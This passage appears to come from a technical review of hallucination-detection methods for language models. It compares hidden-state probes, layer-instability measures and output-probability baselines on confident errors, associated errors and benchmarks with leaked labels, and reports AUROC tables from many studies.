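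Li and colleagues avoided this by stacking. They trained a separate logistic regression on each block to produce one risk score per answer, then combined the five scores with a second logistic regression. The extended version differed only in adding a sixth score, from a classifier trained on the hidden states. They trained the second stage on scores for answers that the first-stage classifiers had not been trained on, because a classifier that had memorised its training answers would otherwise have looked more reliable than it was.

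They evaluated both versions by grouped cross-validation. They divided the prompts into five parts, then trained on four and tested on the fifth, until each part had been the test set once. They repeated this three times with different divisions. The recall task had six responses to each prompt, and all six stayed in the same part so that no classifier was tested on a prompt it had trained on.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Incremental value (95% interval) |
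|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

Hidden states improved prediction in every case, but they helped least on the task where they performed best on their own. Reporting only their standalone AUROC of 0.9438 would have been very misleading about their practical value.

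### Why the gain on recall was so small

The baseline scored 0.9889, so even a perfect detector could have added only 0.0111. The baseline was this strong because the responses kept repeating the same identifiers. The Qwen set contained only 889 distinct identifiers, 238 of them fabricated, so a classifier could learn from the training responses which ones existed. Using only which identifier a response contained gave an AUROC of 0.9826.

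The gains are more similar when measured as a share of the possible improvement. Hidden states closed about 14% of the gap to a perfect AUROC on recall for both models, and 16% for Qwen on multiple choice. For Llama on multiple choice, they closed 24%, or 17% with a fuller baseline. The small gains on recall are therefore due more to the limited room for improvement than to a lack of information in the hidden states.

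Another analysis of Qwen's recall responses supports this. Li and colleagues divided the identifiers into five blocks, tested on each block in turn, and recalculated the labels and hidden states for that block. The baseline fell to 0.809, and hidden states added 0.0285, almost the same as on multiple choice. However, this is a different prediction task, and they do not treat the result as an estimate for unseen identifiers. They had planned to make that estimate separately, but shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of the responses into one group, which they could not split between training and test sets.

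### How the baseline changes the result

Llama's gain on multiple choice shrank when the baseline included its full response. The original baseline contained only the text of the chosen option, but Llama usually explained its choice, and half of its responses were longer than 886 characters. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline score rose from 0.7465 to 0.7689 and the gain from the hidden states fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387 (interval 0.0264 to 0.0515). More than a third of the hidden states' apparent contribution was therefore available in the response text. Qwen usually wrote only a letter, and its gain hardly changed.

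Removing the generation and sampling signals had a far larger effect. Qwen's baseline AUROC on multiple choice fell to 0.568. The incremental value rose to 0.257, almost nine times the original figure, even though the combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.825. A study that compares hidden states only with the text of an answer can therefore report a large gain that would mostly disappear if it included token probabilities.

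The main baseline, which combined all five blocks, also had a small weakness. On multiple choice, Qwen's generation and sampling signals had an AUROC of 0.826 alone, but combining them with the four weak blocks lowered it to 0.820. Hidden states and the other signals together gained 0.023 over the best single block, compared with 0.029 over the main baseline.

The text blocks counted words and short strings of characters, so they may have missed aspects of question difficulty that a better text encoder would capture. The question and its options predicted Qwen's errors with an AUROC of only 0.578. Some of the remaining gain could therefore come from information about the question in the hidden states.

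Kirin tested this possibility more directly on 1,164 logic questions. The baseline used the average and minimum log-probability of the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Adding hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.530 to 0.683, a gain of 0.153. Kirin then added six question features to the baseline, including the question's length and the number of reasoning steps it required. The baseline's AUROC rose to 0.681, and the gain from hidden states fell to 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Hidden states also added little to a simple classifier that read the prompt and the same 48 tokens. With the question features in both baselines, the gain was 0.014, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.050.

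### From hidden states to instability

These experiments used raw hidden states, so they provide only indirect evidence about instability measures. A plain probe that reads one layer cannot calculate how far the state moved from the previous layer or how it would respond to a perturbation. An instability measure might therefore add more than the raw states did, but it might also add less because it reduces thousands of numbers to one or a few.

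The baseline of Li and colleagues already includes output signals that overlap with some instability measures. Agreement between samples overlaps with EigenScore and effective rank, and margins between answer letters overlap with flip distance, which at the last layer is a rescaled logit margin. These instability measures would have to predict errors beyond what the output signals already predict.

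Testing instability specifically requires a second comparison, in which the baseline also includes a plain probe:

Δ(instability) = AUROC(S* + H + I) − AUROC(S* + H)

Here I is the instability measure. If the result is zero, a user could train a plain probe and ignore instability. The result also depends on how well the probe uses the hidden states. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, Li and colleagues obtained a gain of 0.0289 from a logistic regression but only 0.0045 from a neural network modelled on SAPLMA. If the probe is poorly trained, an instability measure can appear to add information that the probe should have found.

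Tong and colleagues' keyword-removal experiment comes closest to this comparison among the studies of instability measures. They tested raw hidden states with and without the effects of removing keywords, and found a gain from including those effects. Srey and colleagues also found a gain over raw states, but they added output entropy together with their measures of spread, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from instability. Neither comparison included a full output-side baseline.

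### A comparison on quantised models

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared plain probes with EigenScore, self-consistency and attention entropy. Self-consistency measures agreement between five sampled answers, and attention entropy measures how widely the last token spreads its attention. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, quantised to 4 bits, which saves memory by storing each weight less precisely. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the three models.

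| Method | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | FEVER | Synthetic facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.904–0.915 | 0.997–0.998 | 0.921–0.960 | 0.998–1.000 |
| Neural-network probe | 0.908–0.925 | 0.998 | 0.927–0.959 | 0.999–1.000 |
| EigenScore | 0.433–0.525 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.497–0.527 | 0.489–0.528 |
| Self-consistency, exact wording | 0.500–0.502 | 0.467–0.505 | 0.500–0.502 | 0.500 |
| Self-consistency, similar meaning | 0.478–0.541 | 0.465–0.522 | 0.425–0.468 | 0.502 |
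| Attention entropy | 0.489–0.603 | 0.866–0.941 | 0.580–0.686 | 0.639–0.774 |

The probes scored far higher than EigenScore and self-consistency, but the experiment gave those two methods almost no way to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The dataset, not the model, supplied a correct and a wrong answer to each prompt, and the probes read the hidden state at the end of each answer. EigenScore and self-consistency instead used new answers that the model sampled from the prompt alone, so neither score depended on which supplied answer was being judged. Aiersilan acknowledges this mismatch and does not conclude that the sampling methods are generally weak.

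The near-perfect results on HaluEval-QA, where another language model wrote the wrong answers, also warrant caution. Attention entropy reached 0.941 for Llama using only the first layer's attention. The model has barely begun to process the text at that layer, so the signal may reflect something simple, such as the answer's length or its overlap with the accompanying passage. A classifier given only the text could have tested this.

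The comparison also had no baseline from output probabilities. It shows that hidden states can be used to distinguish correct from false statements that a model reads, even after quantisation. But it cannot show whether hidden states add information beyond output probabilities, or whether plain probes detect a model's own errors better than instability measures do.

### Matching answers by confidence

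A measure can have positive incremental value without helping to detect overconfident errors, because incremental value averages over answers at every level of confidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the model was confident in 60 of its 300 errors. A new measure that ranked the unconfident answers perfectly but was useless on the confident ones would raise the overall AUROC by 0.09, slightly more than the 0.08 gained from a measure that did the reverse.

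A matched-confidence test removes this ambiguity by comparing only answers with nearly equal output probability. Each wrong answer i is paired with correct answers j whose probability p differs by less than a small amount δ, and the instability score r must rank the wrong one higher:

AUROC(matched) = P( r(i) > r(j), given |p(i) − p(j)| < δ )

The output probability is nearly the same within each pair, so it cannot explain an AUROC well above 0.5. To test for overconfident errors, researchers would use only pairs with high probabilities. They would also need to keep δ small. If they pooled all answers above 0.95, the wrong ones might cluster near 0.95 and the correct ones near 1, and an instability measure could separate them by tracking that difference.

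No published study appears to have run this test in full on an instability measure. Li and colleagues planned to measure how much hidden states add at different levels of token probability, but a numerical fault had affected the recorded probabilities for the recall task. They abandoned the analysis, as the rules they had set in advance required.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, came close to this test with a measure of change across layers. They selected answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95, then compared correct answers with wrong ones that the model repeated in several samples (500 of each for instruction-tuned models). They passed each layer's hidden state through the model's output layer to find the most probable token, and recorded the depth at which that token stopped changing.

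In both groups, the favourite settled in the last 15% of the layers, and the two groups followed similar paths until then. Huang and colleagues conclude that confident hallucinations give "no early warning signal". This counts against the idea that a late change in the favourite reveals a confident error. But the researchers compared average paths and did not calculate an AUROC from individual answers. Their sample is large enough to do so, since with 500 answers in each group a useless measure would usually score between 0.46 and 0.54. Their method also shows only what the output layer can decode from an intermediate state, so a plain probe or another instability measure might still find a difference.

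Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, used a perturbation. The test items were short yes-or-no factual questions. Okutomi chose 40 that GPT-4.1-mini had answered correctly and 40 that it had answered wrongly, all with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Three open models then processed the same questions while Okutomi added small random noise ε to the input vectors, 40 times per question. The sensitivity at layer l was the movement of the last token's hidden state relative to the size of the noise:

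S(l) = ‖h(l, noisy) − h(l, clean)‖ / ‖ε‖

The table gives the average sensitivity at the final layer.

| Model | Confidently correct | Confidently wrong | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.82 | 17.11 | 0.30 (−0.65 to 1.28) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.98 | 15.26 | 0.29 (−0.70 to 1.22) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.51 | 4.51 | 0.00 (−0.32 to 0.32) |

The largest difference is about 0.13 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.54 if the scores are normally distributed. With only 40 questions in each group, the interval for Llama corresponds to AUROCs from about 0.42 to 0.65. Prompt wording had a much larger effect on sensitivity. Asking Llama to check its reasoning before answering lowered its average sensitivity from 16.97 to 10.15.

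The main weakness of this test is that it groups questions by the answers of GPT-4.1-mini, whose hidden states are not public. The open models may have answered some of the "wrong" questions correctly, or with little confidence, as Okutomi notes. The result therefore shows only that questions which mislead one model do not produce noticeably more fragile states in others.

Liang and colleagues' result on invented codes is more encouraging because their geometric margin detected even the wrong codes with almost no output entropy. But that margin measures distance from familiar states, not instability.

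## Whether the signals catch confident errors

Researchers can isolate confident errors by their probability or by their cause. Cheang and colleagues define their associated errors by cause. A model that has learned a strong link between a person and a wrong answer should give that answer confidently, so these errors are a hard test for any internal warning signal. Other researchers have sorted errors by whether rewording the question corrects them, or by whether the model repeats them in every sample.

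### Errors that rest on a learned association

Cheang and colleagues had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 complete sentences about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. They used Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the output changed when they blocked attention to the person's name. They classed an error as associated if the output changed more than it did on average for correct answers.

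| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

The researchers then tested how well several signals separate each kind of error from correct answers. For most signals, they trained on 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, tested on 200 of each, and averaged the results over five random splits. The table gives AUROCs for LLaMA. The first three signals are plain probes.

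| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Final hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Every signal detected unassociated errors well and associated errors poorly. On Mistral, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.92 for unassociated errors and 0.63 for associated errors. An overall score would hide the poor detection of associated errors. With LLaMA's natural mix of errors, a detector with AUROCs of 0.93 for unassociated errors and 0.69 for associated errors would score 0.89 overall.

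The hidden states of associated errors overlap with those of correct answers. At layer 25 of LLaMA, the last-token states for unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity to one another of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for correct answers and for associated errors. Cheang and colleagues also calculated a silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form separate clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The score against correct answers was 0.40 for unassociated errors and 0.002 for associated errors.

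An AUROC of 0.69 is clearly above chance but too low for practical use. At a middling threshold, detection caught 60% of associated errors and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers, compared with 87% and 8% for unassociated errors. Agreement between samples also did better than answer probability, so the model doesn't repeat every associated error each time. Although Wang and colleagues proposed effective rank, they accept that errors from wrong stored knowledge usually show little uncertainty, and recommend correcting them by looking up outside sources or editing the model's knowledge.

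### When sensitivity is a sign of knowledge

Correct answers depend on the name more than guesses do, so a detector based on attention blocking would have to treat a small change as the warning sign.

Such a detector would catch unassociated errors but not associated ones, because of how Cheang and colleagues defined them. Every associated error has a larger shift than the average correct answer. If half of the correct answers fall below that average, the detector would rate every associated error as less likely to be wrong than that half, so its AUROC on associated errors could be at most 0.5. Reversing the rule would bring the AUROC to at least 0.5 on associated errors, but to at most 0.5 on unassociated ones, which are 84% of LLaMA's errors.

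Attention blocking, small random noise and the keyword removal of Tong and colleagues could also give different results for the same answer. With an associated error, the answer could stay the same under noise, change greatly when the name is removed, and improve when only the misleading clue is removed. A single "sensitivity" measure can't represent all three outcomes.

### What the masking labels leave open

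Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels partly determine their results. They used attention blocking to define associated errors, so blocking was bound to affect these errors strongly. They therefore cite separate experiments with corrupted hidden states, which showed the same pattern. These experiments are only partly independent, because corrupting the name's hidden states disrupts the same flow of information as blocking attention to them.

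An error is also more likely to be labelled associated if the model made it with high confidence. In a hypothetical example, blocking the name leaves the model with four equally likely answers. The divergence is 0.32 if the original distribution gave one answer 97% and the others 1% each, but only 0.013 if it gave one answer 40% and the others 20% each. A spread-out distribution changes less because it is already close to the result of guessing. Consistent with this, Cheang and colleagues found low output entropy for correct answers and associated errors, and high entropy for unassociated errors. Answer probability's failure on associated errors (0.49) is therefore partly a result of how the errors were labelled.

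This selection makes associated errors a better substitute for overconfident errors. But it leaves unclear whether the probes fail because these errors come from false associations or because the model is confident in them, whatever the reason. Comparing associated and unassociated errors with the same answer probability would help separate the two explanations.

The 16% share also depends on the cut-off. Many correct answers fall below the average for correct answers, so the same rule would class them as unassociated, although the model presumably recalled them from what it knows about the person. Some wrong answers below the cut-off probably also rest on weaker associations. A lower cut-off would class more errors as associated, including some with less extreme reactions to blocking.

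*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reached a similar conclusion without these labels. It grouped questions by how strongly the entity in the question and the entity in the answer occur together. As this link grew stronger, the model rated its own confidence higher and gave its most common answer more consistently over ten runs, even when that answer was wrong. Every detector tested became less accurate, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the strongest links. The failure on associated errors is therefore unlikely to be due only to masking.

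### Popular names

Associated errors make up a larger share of errors about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues found that they were 29% of LLaMA's errors about the most popular group of people, compared with about 1% for the least popular group. If users mostly ask about well-known people, more than the average of 16% of the errors they see will be associated errors.

Popularity also helps explain why the detectors did well on unassociated errors. Anyone can look up a person's popularity without running the model, yet it separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87. The best probe added only 0.06. Popularity did not separate associated errors from correct answers, because the people in both sets of questions were about equally well known.

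The same distinction appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline questions it could not answer. In one version, they trained it to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had answered correctly. The model learned to refuse questions about unfamiliar subjects, declining 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused of those it had previously answered correctly.

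After training directly on associated errors, the model refused only 33% of new associated errors and 23.5% of unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the hidden states behind associated errors, which they say are too varied for the model to learn a pattern that applies to new cases. They trained only a small set of added parameters for a single pass over 2,000 examples, so more training might raise the refusal rate on associated errors.

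### How a familiar name can suppress a refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) proposes a mechanism that would produce confident errors about familiar people. Researchers at Anthropic broke the activations of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model down into features, which are patterns of activity that tend to represent a recognisable concept, and traced how some features strengthen or weaken others.

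In a conversation with a user, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default. Features for an unfamiliar name strengthen them, and features for a familiar person or a known answer suppress them. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, nothing suppressed the default features, and the model responded with an apology that it could not find a record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, the features for a known answer suppressed the default features, and the model responded "Basketball".

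When the researchers then activated the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed the same features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes gave words that suggested doubt, such as "Hypothetical".

A similar process seems to cause one of the model's ordinary errors. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse to answer. For a less famous researcher, Josh Batson, those features were inactive and the model said it didn't know.

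These experiments suggest that a model can recognise a name without knowing the particular fact. It might then consistently decide to answer but vary in which answer it gives. If ten samples about Karpathy named ten different famous papers, a measure of spread would catch the error, but it would miss the error if they all named the same paper. A hidden-state measure taken before the answer begins could mainly reflect that the name is familiar, which would explain why probes misclassify associated errors as facts.

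The evidence comes from a few prompts given to one model, and the researchers describe it as incomplete. They needed changes much larger than the features' normal activity to produce clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Cheang and colleagues' models also lacked the conversational training that links these features to refusals, so the mechanism can't directly explain their detection results. It fits their refusal experiment better, because they added such training for that experiment.

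Factors other than familiarity probably also influence this pathway. For a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the square root of 27 while it played a preschool student. A feature for hard problems contributed to its reply that it didn't know. The same feature was active when the model played a graduate student, but the model still answered correctly.

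### Errors that no rewording corrects

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Hazel Kim, Yarin Gal and colleagues sort a model's errors by whether it ever gives the right answer when the same question is reworded, rather than by examining its internal processes.

They took factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA and tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Each question had up to 30 paraphrases that added no hints. The researchers combined these with several instructions and five decoding settings, one greedy and four with random sampling. If the model's answer to the original question was wrong, they assigned the question to one of three types:

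- **Semantic illusion:** the model gives the right answer under at least one condition.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** the model never gives the right answer, and says at least once that it is unsure or doesn't know.
- **Confabulation:** the model never gives the right answer and never expresses uncertainty.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations in this scheme. Testing more paraphrases can change an error's label from confabulation to semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the number of confabulations is an upper limit on the number of errors that rewording can't correct. The labels became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

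Kim and colleagues assigned the labels in two ways. In the first, all the instructions asked only for a short answer. In the second, they added an instruction telling the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. They then applied 14 published detection and correction methods to the original questions. The table shows results for seven detectors based on uncertainty estimates. A higher risk score means a stronger warning.

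| Instructions used for labelling | Type | Share of errors | Average risk score | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers only | Confabulation | 36% | 0.54 | 34.2% |
| Short answers only | Semantic illusion | 62% | 0.43 | 35.6% |
| Short answers only | Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 0.61 | 22.9% |
| With "I don't know" | Confabulation | 4% | 0.42 | 50.4% |
| With "I don't know" | Semantic illusion | 64% | 0.42 | 35.9% |
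| With "I don't know" | Expressed uncertainty | 32% | 0.57 | 30.8% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty and missed those answers least often. Kim and colleagues regard this as a failure, since a reader who sees "I don't know" needs no further warning. A detector could perform well overall mainly by flagging answers that already express uncertainty.

This criticism is fair when the scored answer contains the hedge. But the labels apply to questions, and a question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model hedges under any one condition. The detectors were given only the original wording, to which the model may have given a confident wrong answer. Adding the "I don't know" instruction moved about 32% of the errors from confabulation to expressed uncertainty without changing that original answer. The average score for the two types combined hardly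 changed (0.54 and 0.55), as expected if only the labels changed. For many of these questions, the detectors may have flagged a lack of knowledge that the model would have acknowledged if given the option, which is what a user would want.

The remaining confabulations, about 4% of errors, are closer to the overconfident errors this report is about. The model kept giving wrong answers to these questions even when the instructions let it decline, and the detectors missed half of them on average. Miss rates varied across methods with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, so the average is a poor guide to any one method. These scores and miss rates also cover only wrong answers, so a detector that flagged nearly every answer would miss few errors.

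Kim and colleagues then grouped the uncertainty methods by the signal they use. Methods based on the output's wording were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding confabulations. Methods based on the model's internal states were the best at finding confabulations, and they found more confabulations than semantic illusions at every number of paraphrases tested.

This looks encouraging for internal signals, but there were only four such methods, and two of them also belonged to another group. The four include a trained uncertainty classifier and a method based on attention patterns. Only EES, a faster approximation of EigenScore, is closely related to an instability measure described earlier, so the advantage can't be attributed to instability.

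### Whether the two results conflict

Cheang and colleagues found that internal signals fail to detect firmly learned errors, while Kim and colleagues found that they detect persistent errors best. Both findings can be true because an error can persist without being firmly learned. A model that has never learned who an obscure person's father was will answer wrongly however the question is worded, but it may name a different man each time. Kim and colleagues would call this a confabulation, and Cheang and colleagues would probably call it an unassociated error, which internal signals detect well.

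Confabulations fell from 36% of errors to 4% when an added instruction allowed the model to say that it didn't know, so most of them were probably guesses. The earlier instructions had required the model to give an answer and nothing else, so its failure to hedge was weak evidence that it was confident.

Associated errors could belong to either of Kim and colleagues' hallucination types. If the model also stores the right answer, a different wording may bring it out, and the error is a semantic illusion. If it stores only the false association, no wording helps, and the error is a confabulation. Semantic illusions are also a mixed group, because one right answer, even a lucky one, is enough for the label. Each question gets 150 attempts, which combine ten paraphrases, three instructions and five decoding settings. A model with a 1% chance of guessing right on each independent attempt would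 succeed at least once on 78% of such questions. Real attempts are not independent, which lowers the figure. Luck could still matter in some cases, because the median semantic illusion had a right answer under only 13% of the paraphrases for Llama and 17% for Gemma.

The two studies are therefore compatible if internal signals mainly detect missing knowledge. If so, the signals should do worst on confabulations that the model still produces when invited to say "I don't know" and that depend strongly on the question's subject. Nobody appears to have tested this by applying the attention-blocking procedure to Kim and colleagues' confabulations.

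Published results rarely establish whether the signals catch confident errors, and a survey of the field by Kim and colleagues shows why. Of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, 35% defined it as a confident error. When Kim and colleagues asked 24 first authors of such papers, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

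### Confident errors in financial questions

The most direct test of a plain probe on confident errors is in *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026). Wang gave Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B extracts from company filings and asked for figures that required calculation, such as a percentage change. Most of the evidence comes from the FinQA dataset, which supplied about 6,100 questions per model.

Each model answered once by greedy decoding and eight more times by sampling. Wang called an answer confident if all eight samples agreed with it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident FinQA answers were wrong. These errors made up 19% of all answers for Qwen and 5% for Llama.

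The probe was a logistic regression on hidden states from two-thirds of the way through the model, averaged over the response tokens. Wang compared it with token log-probabilities and with P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being correct when it is given the question and answer again. Another classifier combined these output-side signals. The table gives AUROCs for the confident FinQA answers only.

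| Model | Best single output-side signal | Combined output-side signals | Probe before the answer | Probe on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.727 | 0.766 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.699 | 0.701 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.715 | 0.755 |

The probe beat the best single signal by 0.13 to 0.15 and the combination by 0.11 to 0.16, and none of the 95% intervals included zero. Hidden states thus carry information about errors that a model repeats in every sample, where there is almost no spread to measure. If a reviewer could check 20% of Qwen's answers, ranking them by the probe would catch 40% of the confident errors, compared with 23% for P(True).

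The probe's advantage was largest for calculation errors, where the model found the right numbers but combined them wrongly, and for answers with the wrong sign. Among confident answers, its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.74 for calculation errors and 0.74 to 0.81 for sign errors, while the combined output-side signals scored between 0.47 and 0.61. These mistakes arise while the model works from a document in its context, unlike the false associations that Cheang and colleagues studied, so the finance results don't contradict their findings.

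The probe reached an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.73 from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. Reading the answer as well added at most 0.04, so question difficulty may explain a large part of the probe's advantage. Wang did not compare the probe with a text-only classifier, but a control experiment gives some idea of what the text alone can contribute. In a pilot with 800 questions, a probe trained on a copy of Qwen with random weights, which has learned nothing, still reached 0.625. The pilot covered all answers, so the figure for confident answers alone is unknown.

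The findings were weaker on TAT-QA, a second set of questions about financial reports. The probe beat the best single signal by 0.06 to 0.12 among confident answers, but there were only 44 to 74 confident errors per model, and two of the three intervals for this lead included zero. Training the probe on one set and testing it on the other lowered its AUROC over all answers by 0.07 to 0.16, and it usually did worse than the output-side signals.

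## Whether the results survive new datasets and models

When a detector loses accuracy on new data, as the probe in *Confidently Wrong* did, the reason may be that errors look different there. The detector may also have relied on some accident of how the first dataset was put together, without ever learning to recognise errors.

### How a benchmark can leak its labels

A benchmark leaks its labels when its correct and wrong texts differ in ways unrelated to truth, which easily happens when different processes produce them. *HaluEval* (2023) presents 35,000 normal and hallucinated samples. The hallucinations were generated automatically, and ChatGPT chose the most plausible ones. *UHGEval* (2023) gives an example of the prompts used to generate them, an instruction to misunderstand the question's context and intention. Because HaluEval sets these texts beside real ones, a detector can score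 well by recognising which process produced a text.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested how well such differences distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones. In the question-answering part of HaluEval, hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. The researchers trained a logistic regression without the question, using only six features of the answer's text: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with a negation, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, average word length and word variety.

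| Dataset | AUROC of the six text features |
|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.973 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.715 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.525 |

In TruthfulQA, most of the leak comes from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 correct answers and 49 wrong ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 correct answers and no wrong ones. Without the two negation features, the AUROC falls to 0.592. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a denial is often the right answer because the questions invite misconceptions. A detector that has only learned to associate denials with correct answers will fail on datasets without that pattern.

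These figures provide the text-only comparison that Aiersilan's experiment on quantised models lacked. On HaluEval's question-answering part, six crude text features do almost as well as the plain probes did. On TruthfulQA, the probes scored well above the text features, so such surface cues probably explain only part of the probes' score there.

Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether classifiers trained on a model's representations rely on these cues. They trained the classifiers on TruthfulQA and tested them on two new sets of 131 answer pairs. In the first set, the style was reversed, so that the false answer was longer and had the negation and hedging. The second set had no deliberate style. They then repeated the training with a cleaned set of 476 TruthfulQA pairs, chosen so that the six features scored only 0.528. The table gives accuracy with the full training set and, after the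 arrow, with the cleaned one. Chance is 50%.

| Model | Reversed style | Natural style |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% → 45.0% | 63.4% → 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% → 63.4% | 64.1% → 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% → 58.0% | 61.1% → 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% → 63.4% | 66.4% → 63.4% |

The Llama classifier rated the false answer higher in almost three-quarters of the reversed pairs, so it had clearly learned the style. When it was trained on 476 random pairs instead of the cleaned ones, it rated the true answer higher in only 24.2% of the reversed pairs, so the smaller training set does not explain the improvement from cleaning. The Qwen classifier depended on style much less.

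### What PARALLAX tested

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. They ran all the methods on Llama-3.3-70B and a smaller selection on eleven other open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. According to the paper, four of the datasets (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions) put the answer text in the prompt, while the other two (RAGTruth and HaluBench) consist of responses that models wrote freely and that were labelled afterwards.

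To distinguish detecting hallucinations from exploiting leaked labels, the researchers used a text control that measures how many words the hallucinated answer shares with the reference answer. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They flagged any method that scored within 0.05 of the control. One weakness of the control is that it uses the reference answer, and agreement with the reference is close to the definition of a correct answer. The control's formula also gives both answers in a pair the same value, so it can't fully describe what the researchers computed. The six-feature classifier is better evidence of a leak because it has no access to the reference.

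In another check, which doesn't depend on the control, Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own responses to HaluEval's questions, and the AUROC of their best method fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

That method is called DRIFT, and they introduced it in the same paper. It shares only its name with the single-layer probe described earlier. It averages the hidden states of the response at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the model, and subtracts them in pairs. For layers a and b, its features are

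h(b) − h(a), cos(h(a), h(b)) and ‖h(b) − h(a)‖

The researchers' method uses a logistic regression, trained on labelled answers, to weight the features of all six pairs. They were evaluating their own method against its competitors, but they say they fixed its settings before opening the test data for RAGTruth and HaluBench. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | What it reads | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
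|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Hidden state at one layer | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| DRIFT | Differences between layers | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| DRIFT-concat | Hidden states at several layers, no differences | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| HalluShift | Angle between two layers | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| EigenScore | Spread across sampled answers | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Activation variance | Spread across sampled answers, with a trained classifier | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
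| Log-probability | Average over the response's tokens | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Text control | Shared words | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that only SAPLMA, DRIFT and its variant reliably exceed chance on both TruthfulQA and HaluBench. Over all twelve models, DRIFT averaged 0.879 on HaluBench and SAPLMA 0.878. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA averaged 0.706 and DRIFT 0.669.

### What the near-tie says about change between layers

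DRIFT and HalluShift both compare layers, but on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B, DRIFT scored 0.729 and HalluShift 0.429. Hussain and Kantarcioglu take this as a sign that the direction of the change between layers matters, not its size. But DRIFT also learns from labels, which alone could explain its higher score.

DRIFT-concat provides a better comparison. It gives the classifier the hidden states themselves, from three of the four layers, without subtracting them. A linear classifier that puts weights w on a difference could get the same result from the separate states:

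w · (h(b) − h(a)) = w · h(b) − w · h(a)

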